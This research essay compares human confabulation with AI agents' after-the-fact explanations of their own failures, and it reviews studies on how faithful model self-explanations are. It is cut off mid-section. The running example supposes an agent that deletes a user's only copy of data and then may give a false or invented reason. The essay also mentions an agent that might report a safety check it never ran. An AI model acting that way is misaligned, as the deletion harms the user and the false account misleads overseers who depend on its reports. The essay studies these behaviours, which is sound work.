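# What human confabulation research predicts about AI agents explaining their own failures

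## What confabulation is, and what an agent has to go on when it explains itself

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools over many steps to work towards a goal someone has set. Agents write and run code, search files, send messages and book travel, and they sometimes make mistakes. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to free up space on a shared drive, and the agent deletes a folder that held the only copy of a month's survey data. When the researcher asks why, the agent replies within seconds that the folder's name, "tmp_old", suggested temporary files, and that it should have looked inside before deleting anything.

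The reply is clear and plausible, and it may well be true. But the agent wrote it after the deletion, in answer to a question, and the researcher cannot tell from the wording whether the folder's name had any part in what happened. Neurologists and psychologists have studied people in a comparable position for more than a century. These people fluently explain something they did, or something that happened to them, without access to the facts that would make the explanation right. This is called confabulation. Findings about when such explanations go wrong yield predictions that researchers can test on language models.

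### From memory disorders to the split brain

A confabulation is a false or ungrounded account that someone gives sincerely. The idea comes from the study of memory disorders, above all Korsakoff's syndrome. This syndrome is caused by a lack of thiamine (vitamin B1), often after years of heavy drinking, and it damages memory and learning far more than other abilities. Kopelman (2023), in *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome*, describes a 61-year-old patient, C, whose IQ of 90 was not far below his estimated earlier level of 101. C told an interviewer that he had been in hospital for two days, when it had been about ten weeks. He explained his brother's supposed long absence by saying that his brother had moved abroad, but the brother was visiting every week. He also said that he had worked as an aircraft technician the year before, a job he had actually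 held thirty years earlier.

Much of what C said was real but misdated. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015) describe this as the usual pattern in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*. Most confabulations consist of habits and repeated events that the patient mistakes for one particular event, and bizarre stories made up less than 5% of the total in the studies they cite. A listener therefore has little to help them recognize a confabulation. One of their patients, MG, told a radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed that MG had problems too and sent him for a scan. There was no friend, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

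Questions can prompt confabulation. Since Karl Bonhoeffer in 1901, clinicians have distinguished confabulations that arise unprompted from "momentary" ones that fill a gap in memory, and the review *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* traces how the second kind came to be called "provoked". An agent's retrospective account, meaning an explanation of an action written after its outcome, is closest to the provoked kind, since it usually answers somebody's question. Further questions do not necessarily help. Bortolotti (2017), in *Stranger than Fiction*, gives the example of Henry, a man with frontal brain damage who has been married for thirty years but says it has been four months. When someone asks how he then has four children, he says they are adopted, though they are his biological children. He invented the second answer to defend the first, and an agent cross-examined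 about its first explanation may do the same.

Confabulation does not require memory loss. In the 1970s the neuroscientists Michael Gazzaniga and Joseph LeDoux worked with patients who had undergone surgery for severe epilepsy that cut the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain. What such a patient sees to the left of centre goes to the right half of the brain, which controls the left hand but in most people cannot speak. The experimenters showed one patient two pictures at the same time, a chicken claw to the left half of the brain and a snow scene to the right half, and asked him to point to related pictures. His right hand pointed to a chicken and his left hand to a shovel. Gazzaniga recalls in MPR News' *The roots of consciousness* (2017) that when they asked the patient why, he answered that the claw belonged with the chicken, and added, "you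 need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed."

The speaking half of the patient's brain had never seen the snow. It had seen a claw and could see the left hand pointing at a shovel, and it produced a story that fitted both. The first part of his answer, about the chicken, was correct because the speaking half had chosen the chicken. He invented the second part, about the shovel, but gave no sign that it was different. Gazzaniga's *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998) calls the source of such stories the "interpreter". *A little history goes a long way* (LeDoux, Michel and Lau, 2020) recounts a starker case, in which experimenters flashed the words "stand up" to the right half of a patient's brain, which could read. He stood, and when they asked aloud why, he said that he needed to stretch.

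This evidence has limits. The patients were few, and Gazzaniga concedes in the same article that the first three his group studied proved unusual. The separation is also incomplete. *Visual integration across fixation* points to growing evidence that split-brain patients can say that something has appeared on the "wrong" side, and where. Still, the stories about the shovel and the stretch are hard to read as anything but guesses. Roser and Gazzaniga (2004), in *Automatic Brains—Interpretive Minds*, go further and propose that everyone's brain runs such an interpreter all the time, and that it becomes visible only when it has poor information to work from. Split-brain patients alone cannot establish that. It also takes evidence from healthy people, such as Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson's shoppers, who misreported why they had picked an item, and the experiments on choice blindness, in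 which people defend a choice they never made. If the proposal is right, the same process produces both good and bad explanations, depending on the information it has, and the speaker cannot feel the difference.

### Lies, mistakes and hallucinations

Unlike a liar, a confabulator has no true account to hide. Confabulation is harder to distinguish from an honest mistake, and Bortolotti uses three imaginary shoppers to show the difference. Each picks the rightmost of four identical pairs of stockings and, when asked why, says that it was the brightest. Sylvia believes this and picked the pair for that reason, so she is wrong about the stockings but right about why she chose them. Roberto picked it because of its position on the table but doesn't know that position influenced him, so he is confabulating. Position influenced Swati too, but she takes the question as a request for a justification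 and gives the sort of reason that generally counts in favour of stockings.

The researcher can't tell from the agent's sentence about the folder name alone why the agent deleted the folder. The deletion may really have depended on the name, in which case the agent misjudged the folder but reported its reason correctly. An out-of-date line in an instruction file may have caused the deletion, with the name being only a plausible explanation. The model may have treated the question as a request for whatever would best excuse the deletion. Or the agent may have lied. It might have written to itself, before acting, that deleting the largest folder was the quickest way to finish, and then told the researcher that the name was the reason.

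Finding out that an explanation was true doesn't settle whether it was confabulated. Bernecker (2017), in *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation*, argues that a confabulated memory lacks a causal link to the past, so it can be true by accident. Bortolotti also prefers definitions based on poor grounding to those based on falsehood. An agent that blames ambiguous names for every deletion will sometimes be right, but that is no evidence that its next explanation will be correct.

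Hallucination is the usual word for a fluent false statement by a language model about anything at all. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (Sarkar, 2024) describes the New York lawyers who filed a brief full of non-existent cases that ChatGPT had supplied. They had tried to check one of the cases by asking ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT said it was. Those were claims about the world, and a legal database would have shown they were false. Confabulation, in the sense that matters for agents, is narrower because it concerns the speaker's own action and the reasons for it, which often can't be looked up in any database. One account can contain both faults. For example, an agent might describe a warning message that no tool ever returned and then give that message as its reason for acting.

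Researchers who study models' explanations distinguish between plausible and faithful ones. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people or resembles what a person would say, and faithful if it names what actually produced the behaviour, even if that sounds odd. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) describes models' explanations of themselves as "highly plausible, questionably faithful". It adds that a model can give a wrong answer and still faithfully explain how it got there, so an agent's failure does not by itself discredit its account of that failure.

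### How an agent works, and what it has left afterwards

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each new token depends on the context, which is the text the model can read at that moment. At the start of a task, the context holds the developer's instructions, the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. Many models first produce a reasoning trace, which is text they write for themselves before they answer or act. The model may then write a tool call, a structured line that names a tool and specifies what to do with it, such as run a command or open a file. The surrounding software, not the model, carries out the call and adds the result to the context. The model then writes the next step based on the longer context, and the cycle repeats, perhaps hundreds of times.

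The same software can keep an action log, a record of what the agent did and what came back. Anthropic uses "transcript" or "trace" for the complete record of a trial, including outputs, tool calls, reasoning and intermediate results. OpenAI's *Trace grading* uses "trace" for the end-to-end log of decisions, tool calls and reasoning steps. "Reasoning trace" is a narrower term that covers only the model's own preliminary text. Anthropic also distinguishes the record from the outcome. An agent may end by writing that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database.

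On a long task, tool results, the model's reasoning and the user's messages build up in the context until they reach the length limit, or until the developer is paying for text that no longer helps (He, 2026, *Context engineering*). Developers may clear old tool results, let the agent save notes to a file, or use compaction, in which a model reads the entire history and writes a summary that replaces all the earlier turns (tianpan.co, 2026). The summary leaves out detail by design, so an agent that has been through compaction may be answering questions about step 12 from one sentence about steps 1 to 40.

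So when the researcher asks why the folder is gone, the software adds the question to whatever context remains, and the model writes a reply in the way it writes everything else. What it can draw on varies from system to system:

| Material | Within reach when the question arrives? | What it bears on |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and messages | Usually, unless a summary has replaced them | What people asked for |
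| Tool calls and their results | The recent ones, as a rule | What the agent did and saw |
| Reasoning trace | In some systems; others drop it | What the model wrote before acting |
| Summaries and saved notes | Where the system makes them | Whatever survived the shortening |
| Full action log | Only if someone supplies it, or a tool for reading it | The whole sequence of steps |
| The internal computation behind the action | Not as text | What actually drove the choice |
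| General knowledge from training | Always | How failures like this usually come about |

General knowledge is the only source an agent always has, and a confabulated account would consist of it. A model's training data includes many post-mortems about deleted folders, so it can write a plausible one about a deletion it has no record of.

Sarkar argues that an explanation is simply another execution of the model. If information about the first run (such as the activations, the numbers the network computes on its way to each token) is not available to the second, then it is "theoretically impossible" for the explanation to reflect it. The argument is valid, but experiments have to establish whether any of that information remains available. We can't infer the answer from the fact that a model writes one token after another. Even if he is right, an agent with its tool calls and reasoning trace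 still in context can work out a good deal about its own conduct, much as an outside investigator would from the same record. Its explanation could then be correct without privileged access, meaning knowledge of its own states that an observer with the same outward evidence lacks.

### What "why" asks for

"Why did you do that?" combines at least three questions, but an agent will usually answer it with one paragraph.

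Some questions about a failure concern what happened, such as which command deleted the folder, at which step, and whether the agent had listed the contents first. If the log is complete, anyone can answer them from it, and an agent that gets them wrong has misread its context or lost part of it.

The log may show that, before the deletion, the agent read the folder's name, a request to be quick, and an old note that listed the folder as disposable. It does not show which of these influenced the deletion. The order of events is evidence about causes, but the patient who pointed to the shovel also had the order right and still explained the choice incorrectly.

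The researcher may care most about what would have changed the agent's behaviour, since the aim is to stop the failure happening again. Experiments can answer this by changing one thing and running the agent again. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025) do this on a small scale in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*. In one example, a model reads about an older man sweeping the ground while another person enters a building, and has to judge whether it follows that the older man is outdoors. The model assigns 99.8% probability to "neutral", meaning that the text does not settle the question. When the experimenters insert one word to make the building "greyish", the model assigns 93.8% to "yes, it follows". It explains that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors and does not mention "greyish". No person would have guessed that this word mattered either, so it took an experiment to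 find it.

What caused an outcome and what would have changed it are related questions, but their answers can differ. If the folder's name and the old note were each enough to lead the agent to delete the folder, removing either one would change nothing, but that wouldn't show that neither had any influence. A rule that blocked all deletions would have saved the data, but its absence hardly explains why the agent chose that folder. As Herrewijnen and colleagues stress, the same model can also give different outputs to identical input, so one rerun in which the folder survives proves very little.

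### Two senses of faithfulness

Siegel and colleagues also distinguish two ways a model's explanation can be faithful. It has explanatory faithfulness if it correctly describes how the model reached its decision, and causal faithfulness if the decision depended on the text of the explanation. Only reasoning that the model writes before it answers can be causally faithful, because an answer cannot depend on text that did not yet exist. An explanation written afterwards can still have explanatory faithfulness.

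A reasoning trace may influence an action and still leave out something that shaped both, such as a hint in the instructions. It may also have no effect, so that the agent would have done the same without it. In the case of the researcher with the missing folder, the apologetic reply came after the deletion and cannot have caused it, even if the reply is accurate, while a line in the reasoning trace might have. A later explanation can still affect what the agent does next. If the agent explains step 12 and keeps working, the explanation is in the context when the model writes step 13, and the agent may act on it from then on, whether or not it is correct.

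The simplest way to measure the explanatory kind is to insert words into a model's input, pick out the cases where a word changed the answer, and count how often the explanation mentions that word. But a model can get a perfect score by repeating its whole input every time. Let *I* be 1 if the inserted word changed the answer and 0 if it did not, and let *E* be 1 if the explanation mentions the word and 0 if it does not. Siegel and colleagues score a model by the correlation between *E* and *I* over many cases, so it gains nothing by mentioning everything or by mentioning words at random. Like a model that repeats its whole input, an incident report that lists nine possible contributing factors may well include the right one without helping the reader identify it.

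Across 75 models from 13 families, ranging from 500 million to 72 billion parameters, the larger and more capable models were more faithful on every measure the team used. This is evidence against the blanket claim that models cannot explain themselves. But the result comes from inserting single words in short classification tasks, which are very different from the work of an agent 200 steps into a task.

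### What the comparison with people assumes

Comparing an agent to C or the split-brain patient implies that the process explaining an action lacks information about some of its causes and fills the gap with what usually causes such actions. Whether this describes a language model depends on which information reaches the text. Researchers can investigate that without deciding whether models are conscious or feel anything when they apologise.

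The word "sincerely" in the definition is hard to apply to a model. A person speaks sincerely when they believe what they say. On the least demanding reading, a model does so when there is no evidence in its instructions, its reasoning trace or (where researchers can examine it) its internal activity that it is holding back a different account. Some cases will stay undecided on this reading, and to that extent a verdict of confabulation is weaker for a model than for C.

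People may also have motives for confabulating. LeDoux and colleagues connect the split-brain stories to the discomfort of finding one's body doing something one did not start, and Bortolotti thinks confabulating helps people see themselves as competent and coherent. A model may not have these needs, though it has learned from the writing of people who do. Predictions that assume the explainer lacks information are therefore safer to apply to agents than predictions that assume it wants to think well of itself.

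The other big difference is that an agent often has a word-for-word record of its last fifty steps in its context, whereas C had no transcript of his ten weeks in hospital. If the comparison holds, an agent with its context intact should be fairly reliable about what it did and much less reliable about why, and after compaction it should start making mistakes about both.

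## Giving a plausible cause in place of the real one

In what looked like a consumer survey, psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked 52 passers-by in a shop which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality (*Telling More Than We Can Know*, 1977). People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons. Virtually everyone said no when the interviewer then asked directly whether position could have affected their choice.

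Unlike the split-brain patient with the shovel, the shoppers had healthy brains and could see which pair was on the right. They didn't know that its position had influenced them, but they still had no trouble giving reasons for their choice.

### Where the reasons come from

Nisbett and Wilson argue that people who explain their own behaviour rarely consult a memory of what caused it. Instead, they report what they judge to be a plausible cause of that kind of behaviour. Suppose someone says she enjoyed a party because she liked the people there. On this account, she asked herself why people enjoy parties and came up with the usual answer. The only private information she used came from a quick check that the people she most dislikes weren't there.

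Some of these theories are explicit rules, as when a driver says he stopped because the light changed. Others are assumptions shared by a culture, or patterns people believe they have noticed in themselves. When none of these applies, people judge whether the cause and the effect seem to belong together. For example, a fine weave seems like a reason to prefer a pair of stockings, but the pair's position on a table doesn't.

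If people explain themselves this way, they should overlook real causes that seem implausible and blame plausible causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson found both errors. They had 81 students memorise word pairs such as "ocean–moon" and later asked them, among other things, to name a detergent. Across eight target words, including Tide, the pairs doubled the rate at which students gave the target, from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known brand, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box. In another study, people watched a film while a power saw ran in the hall outside. The noise had no detectable effect on their ratings of the film, yet 55% said it had lowered at least one rating.

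In an experiment that Norman Maier published in 1931, some people denied the real cause of their idea and credited a false one. Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When they were stuck, he walked past and casually set one cord swinging. Typically within 45 seconds, they tied a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the swinging cord when they explained how they got the idea. Some had earlier seen Maier twirl a weight on a cord, a hint that he had shown to be useless. All of these people credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

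### When the plausible cause is the real one

Nisbett and Wilson expected people to report the cause of their behaviour accurately when that cause is easy to notice or remember, when it is plausible, and when there are few other plausible causes. For example, if a stranger walks up and hits you, you will correctly say that you dislike him because he hit you.

Nisbett and Nancy Bellows tested this by having women read a long file on an applicant for a job at a crisis centre. The experimenters varied whether the file described the applicant as attractive, gave her superb academic credentials, said she had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or said she had been in a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and said how much each of these five facts had influenced each rating. A second group, the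 observers, never saw the file. They read one-line descriptions of the facts and predicted how such facts would influence their own judgments.

| Quality rated | Correlation of readers' reports with the true effects | Correlation of readers' reports with observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | .94 | .99 |
| Sympathy | .14 | .84 |
| Flexibility | .11 | .77 |
| Likeability | −.31 | .89 |

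Most people know that good grades suggest intelligence, so the readers were right about what had shaped that rating. The observers, who had read nothing, did just as well, at .98. On the other three qualities, the readers' reports had little or no relation to what had influenced their ratings, but they closely resembled the observers' guesses.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that a person's report shows awareness of a cause only if it is more accurate than the report of an observer who has just a general description of the situation. By this test, neither the .94 for intelligence nor the −.31 for likeability is evidence of awareness.

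### What this predicts for agents

The theory predicts that AI agents will explain their failures accurately when the cause is ordinary and inaccurately when it is odd, but with equal fluency in both cases. If the agent on the shared drive deleted the folder because of its name, it will probably say so, because a name like that is a plausible reason to delete a folder. If it deleted the folder because the folder came last in a directory listing, it will probably still cite the name.

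Nisbett and Wilson also listed circumstances in which they expected people to go wrong, and several have close equivalents in an agent's work:

- **Position and order.** People find it outrageous that the order of items could change their judgement. An agent may pick a tool because of its place in the list of tools and then praise its suitability.
- **Things that did not happen.** An agent may go ahead because no warning came back, but an absent warning leaves no line in the log to point to.
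- **Small causes of large effects.** People look for a cause as big as the damage. An agent that has lost a month of data may blame unclear instructions when a single stray word tipped the decision.
- **Delay.** As people forget what was present at the time, their explanations become more stereotyped. An agent reaches the same state when compaction removes the relevant steps from its context.

The theory also predicts that people's confidence in an explanation will be a poor guide to whether it is correct. Nisbett and Wilson expected people to feel certain when the possible causes are few, prominent and plausible, whether or not they had any influence.

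It would count against the prediction if models correctly reported causes that no general theory would suggest, or if they gave better explanations than an outsider with the same evidence.

### Objections to the stocking study

Nisbett and Wilson themselves concede that shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly, and that in several of their studies the hidden influence may have been only one of the causes, in which case people who named another weren't wrong. They also chose situations in which they thought people would make mistakes. They add that most of the influences they had expected turned out to have no effect, so they were no better at predicting than their subjects. Other psychologists objected to the statistics in the job-applicant study, and their reanalysis of its data found clear evidence that the readers had some access to their own reasons.

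Ben Newell and David Shanks raised a more basic objection in a 2014 critical review of research on unconscious influences on decisions. Shoppers usually look along a row and compare each item with the ones before it. If the last item they examine gets a slight advantage, the rightmost pair will tend to look best, and a shopper who says "it looked the best" has correctly reported the reason for her choice. Position mattered only because it determined the order in which she looked, so her denial that it influenced her is weak evidence that she was unaware of her reasons. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested "shopping around" as a possible explanation of the effect but did not draw this conclusion.

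In a related criticism, *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), an article in the journal *Philosophy*, argues that sceptics have asked people about the psychological causes of a decision process and treated the answers as reports on the process itself. It also argues that they have equated introspection with other things, such as reasoning about oneself or looking back on what one did.

These objections weaken the stocking study as evidence about introspection, but they matter less to someone repairing an agent, who wants to know the remote causes too. If the agent truthfully tells the researcher that the missing folder looked disposable but omits the old note that made it look that way, the researcher will not know to delete the note. The objections matter more to experimenters scoring explanations, because a test that fails every explanation that omits one chosen influence will sometimes fail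 one that correctly names the immediate reason.

The evidence was also thinner than the 1977 article's fame suggests. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, called the article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but observed that no empirical research programme was continuing its work.

### Comparing people with observers

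Studies of clinical psychologists and stockbrokers had troubled Nisbett and Wilson from the start. These professionals had stated how heavily they weighed each test score or financial indicator in their judgements, and the stated weights matched the real ones at least to some extent. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that they were reciting rules from their training. To test this, they wrote, an experimenter would need to know whether a stockbroker's account of his own weights predicted them any better than his account of his neighbour's.

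Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, ran a modern version with such a control, in five studies with 1,144 people. In three of the studies, participants made 100 choices, each between two options that differed on nine attributes. The options were rental homes in two of these studies and films in the third. Participants then reported how much weight they had given each attribute and whether they had used any of three common shortcuts, such as deciding on one attribute alone. The researchers fitted mathematical models to each person's choices to recover the weights they had actually used.

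The average correlation between reported and fitted weights was 0.80 and 0.86 for homes and 0.57 for films. Some of this accuracy was easy to achieve, because about half the participants in the studies of homes had used a single attribute and only had to name it. Excluding participants who used a single attribute, the averages were 0.75 and 0.82 for homes and 0.52 for films, still far above the near-zero accuracy in three of the four rows of the job-applicant table. People knew less about their method than about their weights. Those who had used a given shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as those who hadn't.

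High accuracy alone does not contradict Nisbett and Wilson. The attributes were on the screen, and everyone knows that size and traffic noise matter when renting a home, so the study met their conditions for accurate reports. The comparison with observers is a harder test of their theory. Morris and colleagues matched each observer with a chooser, showed the observer all the chooser's decisions, and paid for accurate estimates of the chooser's weights.

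An observer of this kind can apply general knowledge about what people want in a home and notice patterns in the choices, such as that this person always takes the quieter street. The chooser can do both as well, and the result might pass for self-knowledge. If the chooser is only as accurate as the observer, there is no reason to think the chooser has anything more to go on. Any extra accuracy has to come from privileged access. The choosers were more accurate than the observers, and also more accurate than a sample of decision scientists had predicted.

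Nisbett and Wilson foresaw a limit to this evidence. They accepted that people have private knowledge of what they attended to and intended, and that this knowledge sometimes makes their explanations more accurate than an observer's, even without direct access to how they made the decision. A chooser who remembers focusing on the rent in every pair may be relying on this knowledge. Her privileged access is to a memory of her attention, which may have faded, or may never have formed if something less noticeable influenced her choice.

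Experimenters can run the comparison more strictly on agents than on people, because they can give a second model the first one's full context and ask it to explain the first one's action. The second model has to be about as capable as the first, and it has to see the first one's reasoning trace if the first one can. Otherwise the first model could explain its action better just because it was more capable or had read text that the second hadn't.

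### Models that report random preferences

*Self-Interpretability* (Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues, 2025) adapted the attribute-weight design for language models. The team included Adam Morris, the lead author of the human study. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, which means they trained the models further, on examples of choices made by 100 imaginary characters. A character called Macbeth, for instance, chose between pairs of condos that differed on five attributes. The researchers drew each character's weights at random between −100 and +100, so Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The models saw 50 choices per character but never saw the weights.

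The models then made new choices, which confirmed that they had learned the preferences. The weights behind these choices correlated with the random targets at .84 for GPT-4o and .87 for GPT-4o-mini. The researchers also asked the models how heavily they weighed each attribute, in separate conversations where the models could not see any choices. The weights they reported correlated with the weights they actually used at .54 and .50, respectively.

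As a control for general knowledge, the original models answered the same questions without the fine-tuning. Their reports correlated with the fine-tuned models' weights at .10 and −.01. Common sense about what people want in a condo was therefore almost useless for predicting the weights, so the fine-tuned models must have had some other source. This is the clearest evidence against the prediction that models will report only plausible causes.

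Plunkett and colleagues did not show that an agent can look back at a decision, and they take no position on whether the models introspect. The models were describing stable preferences that training had put into them, and training on the choices may have also taught them a matching self-description. They also reported their preference weights without first announcing a choice, whereas the agent in the shared-drive example has to explain a particular act after committing it.

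### Whether an explanation helps someone predict the model

An explanation that names the real reasons should help a reader predict what the model will do in a similar case. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested this idea on 18 models, including some from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. For example, a model would read a description of a patient, judge whether the patient had heart disease, and explain its judgement. A second model, the predictor, would then guess the first model's answer for a slightly different patient, once without the explanation and once with it. The team used 7,000 such pairs of cases from seven datasets, covering health, business and moral dilemmas.

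If *A*₀ is the predictors' accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ their accuracy with it, the score is

(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀),

which is the share of the predictors' errors that the explanation removes. For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to about 82%, so its explanations removed a little over a third of the errors. The scores of the 18 models ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%. For the Qwen 3 models, whose full reasoning traces were available, the team also gave predictors the trace in place of the explanation. The traces helped too, though less, perhaps because they were more than five times as long. A smaller user study for *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) used the same kind of task with people, who had to predict "the robot's" answer rather than give their own.

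A plausible guess could also help a predictor, so these gains alone do not refute Nisbett and Wilson. Mayne and colleagues therefore ran the observer test, replacing each explanation with one from a model of a different family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations did better in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. Gemma 3, the only family without reasoning traces, had the smallest advantage but still had one, so private access to a trace cannot explain the whole effect.

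Models gain only a small advantage from using their own explanations. The GPT-5 models scored 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with another family's. Across the five families, another family's explanations provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit. Nisbett and Wilson's theory can account for all but a small part of what these explanations contain.

In other tests, models have shown no special knowledge of themselves. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, describes an experiment by Song and colleagues on sampling temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. Models were no better at predicting their own temperature than at predicting that of other models.

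Between 5% and 15% of the explanations in Mayne and colleagues' test were highly misleading, meaning that all five predictors guessed wrong after reading them. In one dilemma, a self-driving car could go straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to go straight and explained that, with equal numbers, it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the experimenters swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. A moral philosopher might offer the same principle, but it didn't govern GPT-5.2's choice.

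Two details of these results fit the prediction less well. When models estimated people's incomes, changes in education and occupation were associated with more misleading explanations, while changes in race, sex and age made no difference. Misleading explanations therefore did not cluster around causes that might seem odd or embarrassing. Explanations also raised predictors' accuracy more when models reported high confidence in their answers, by about 12 points against 4.5 for low-confidence answers, although models seldom reported low confidence. The models gave their explanations sometimes before the answer and sometimes after it, so the scores do not measure after-the-fact explanations alone.

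### Where the explanations fail

Asking a model what would have changed its decision is a more direct test. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) reports such a test of seven models on three datasets. Harry Mayne, its lead author, gives the example of a model that rates a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 as at high risk of heart disease. A clinician asks what would have made the rating low. If the rating changes at 110, the answer "80" is true but tells the clinician little, and "130" is false because the rating would still be high.

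When the researchers asked for a change that would alter the decision, the models almost always gave a valid answer but changed far more than necessary. When the researchers asked for the smallest such change, the models rarely gave a valid answer because they changed too little. Telling the models to consider candidate changes and work out how they would respond to each made almost no difference.

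This is roughly what Nisbett and Wilson would expect. A model can infer from general medical knowledge that lower blood pressure means lower risk, so it gets the direction right. But the point at which its own judgement flips is specific to that model, so it can't learn it from a textbook. An agent that says "I would have kept the folder if the name had been clearer" is also making a claim about what would flip its own judgement.

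Models also report what a situation would lead a reader to expect. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, gave four models an impossible data-submission task in which the system rejected every attempt for a new reason. With each tool call, the models had to rate their state from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). One tool only returned a message, but its description said it would clear "internal caches" and reset the system to a neutral state. After using it, the models lowered their ratings by an average of 1.17 points. A tool with a neutral description produced smaller drops. None of the study's 200 runs succeeded, so nothing about the task had improved.

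The description alone produced the effect, which persisted in two of the four models despite an explicit instruction to ignore such language. Szeider points out that the wording might have changed some internal state that the ratings tracked accurately. Either way, the ratings were a poor guide to how the task was going. The models gave them during the work and about their own state, so they are only indirect evidence about explanations of past actions. But an agent that adjusts its reports to a tool's description might also report that a "safety check" had checked something when it hadn't.

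An especially clear case comes from 2025, when Anthropic's researchers were able to compare a model's explanation with the computation behind its answer. They traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the approximate size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and together they gave 95. Asked how it had done this, the model described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. The explanation was wrong even though adding two small numbers is an ordinary task. The prediction should therefore require the process behind the behaviour to be ordinary, and an observer who sees only the behaviour can't tell whether it is.

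Most tests don't observe the model's internal computation. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that when an explanation omits a known influence, the computation that produced the explanation may never have used that influence, or may have used it without the explanation mentioning it. The transcripts look the same in both cases, so these tests can't distinguish them.

The test closest to an agent's apology comes from *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026). Six frontier models tried to pick out the answer that a teenager had written, then explained their judgement after the experimenters revealed the truth. They blamed the text or the set-up in only 4 of 603 sessions. One especially self-critical model used some form of the word "stereotype" in 68 of its 114 explanations, admitting for example that it had taken enthusiasm for sport and a slip in grammar as signs of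 adolescence. The bias affected this model more than any other, so an articulate confession is no sign of good judgement.

### Training models to explain themselves

If models explain themselves badly because their training doesn't reward accurate self-explanation, adding such a reward should help. Plunkett and colleagues trained their models on the correct weights for half of the imaginary characters and tested them on the other half. The correlation between reported and actual weights rose from .54 to .74 for GPT-4o and from .50 to .75 for GPT-4o-mini. The training also improved the models' reports about preferences that the researchers had not given them.

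In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) studied failures like the "greyish" one, in which a word changes a model's answer but the model doesn't mention it. For example, a text might say that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report, and the model judges that Jordan wanted to be helpful. When the researchers insert "secretly", the model may decide that Jordan wanted to take the credit. In other cases, they added a hint about what the user's teacher believed. They compared two kinds of training on two models of 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

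In the first kind, the models learned to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. For inserted words, the correlation between their answers and the truth rose from −0.01 to 0.54 in one model and from 0.11 to 0.55 in the other. But when the experimenters asked for an ordinary explanation, the same models often wrote that the word had made no difference when it had.

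The second kind was reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many attempts and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. An explanation earned the reward if it mentioned an insertion that had changed the decision, or left out one that had not. The correlation between an insertion's influence on the decision and its mention in the explanation rose from near zero to as much as 0.66, and reached 0.69 on a type of question not included in training. Nisbett and Wilson thought people omit odd causes because they have no access to them. After training, these models mentioned many odd causes, so they could access at least some of the information.

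That does not establish privileged access, because a second model might learn equally well which insertions tend to change the first one's answers. Only the observer test could distinguish the two explanations. Training on inserted words carried over to hints about the teacher's opinion in only one of the two models, and only weakly. The models' explanations also became shorter, which reduces false mentions but gives the reader less context. Cheah and colleagues determined which insertions mattered before training began, and they caution that a model's decisions change as it trains, so part of the gain may reflect models drifting towards the old labels.

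Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change if they removed a cue from the question. The training labels were fixed and described the model's original behaviour, but its behaviour shifted somewhat during training. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79%, 82% and 63% of the time on three tasks.

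They then transplanted internal activity from one question to another. The changes that shifted the model's answer also shifted its explanation, with a correlation of 0.89 across the positions they tried, so the explanation apparently drew on much of the same internal activity as the answer. Transcripts cannot provide this kind of evidence, and nothing in Nisbett and Wilson's theory would lead us to expect this result.

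The effect appeared only when the training also kept the model's behaviour close to its starting point. Without that constraint, the behaviour drifted further, and the explanations described the original model better than the current one. A developer who trains an agent to explain itself could therefore end up with accurate-sounding explanations of an earlier version, unless someone keeps testing them against the agent's current behaviour.

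## Whether a model can consult its earlier internal states

Guo and colleagues found that a model's explanation can draw on much of the same internal activity as its answer. But an agent often explains an action long afterward, sometimes hundreds of steps later. Sarkar argued that an explanation is a separate run of the model, so it can reflect the earlier run only if information passes from one to the other. Some information does pass in a transformer, the type of neural network behind nearly all current language models.

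### What a transformer keeps

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers, often several dozen of them:

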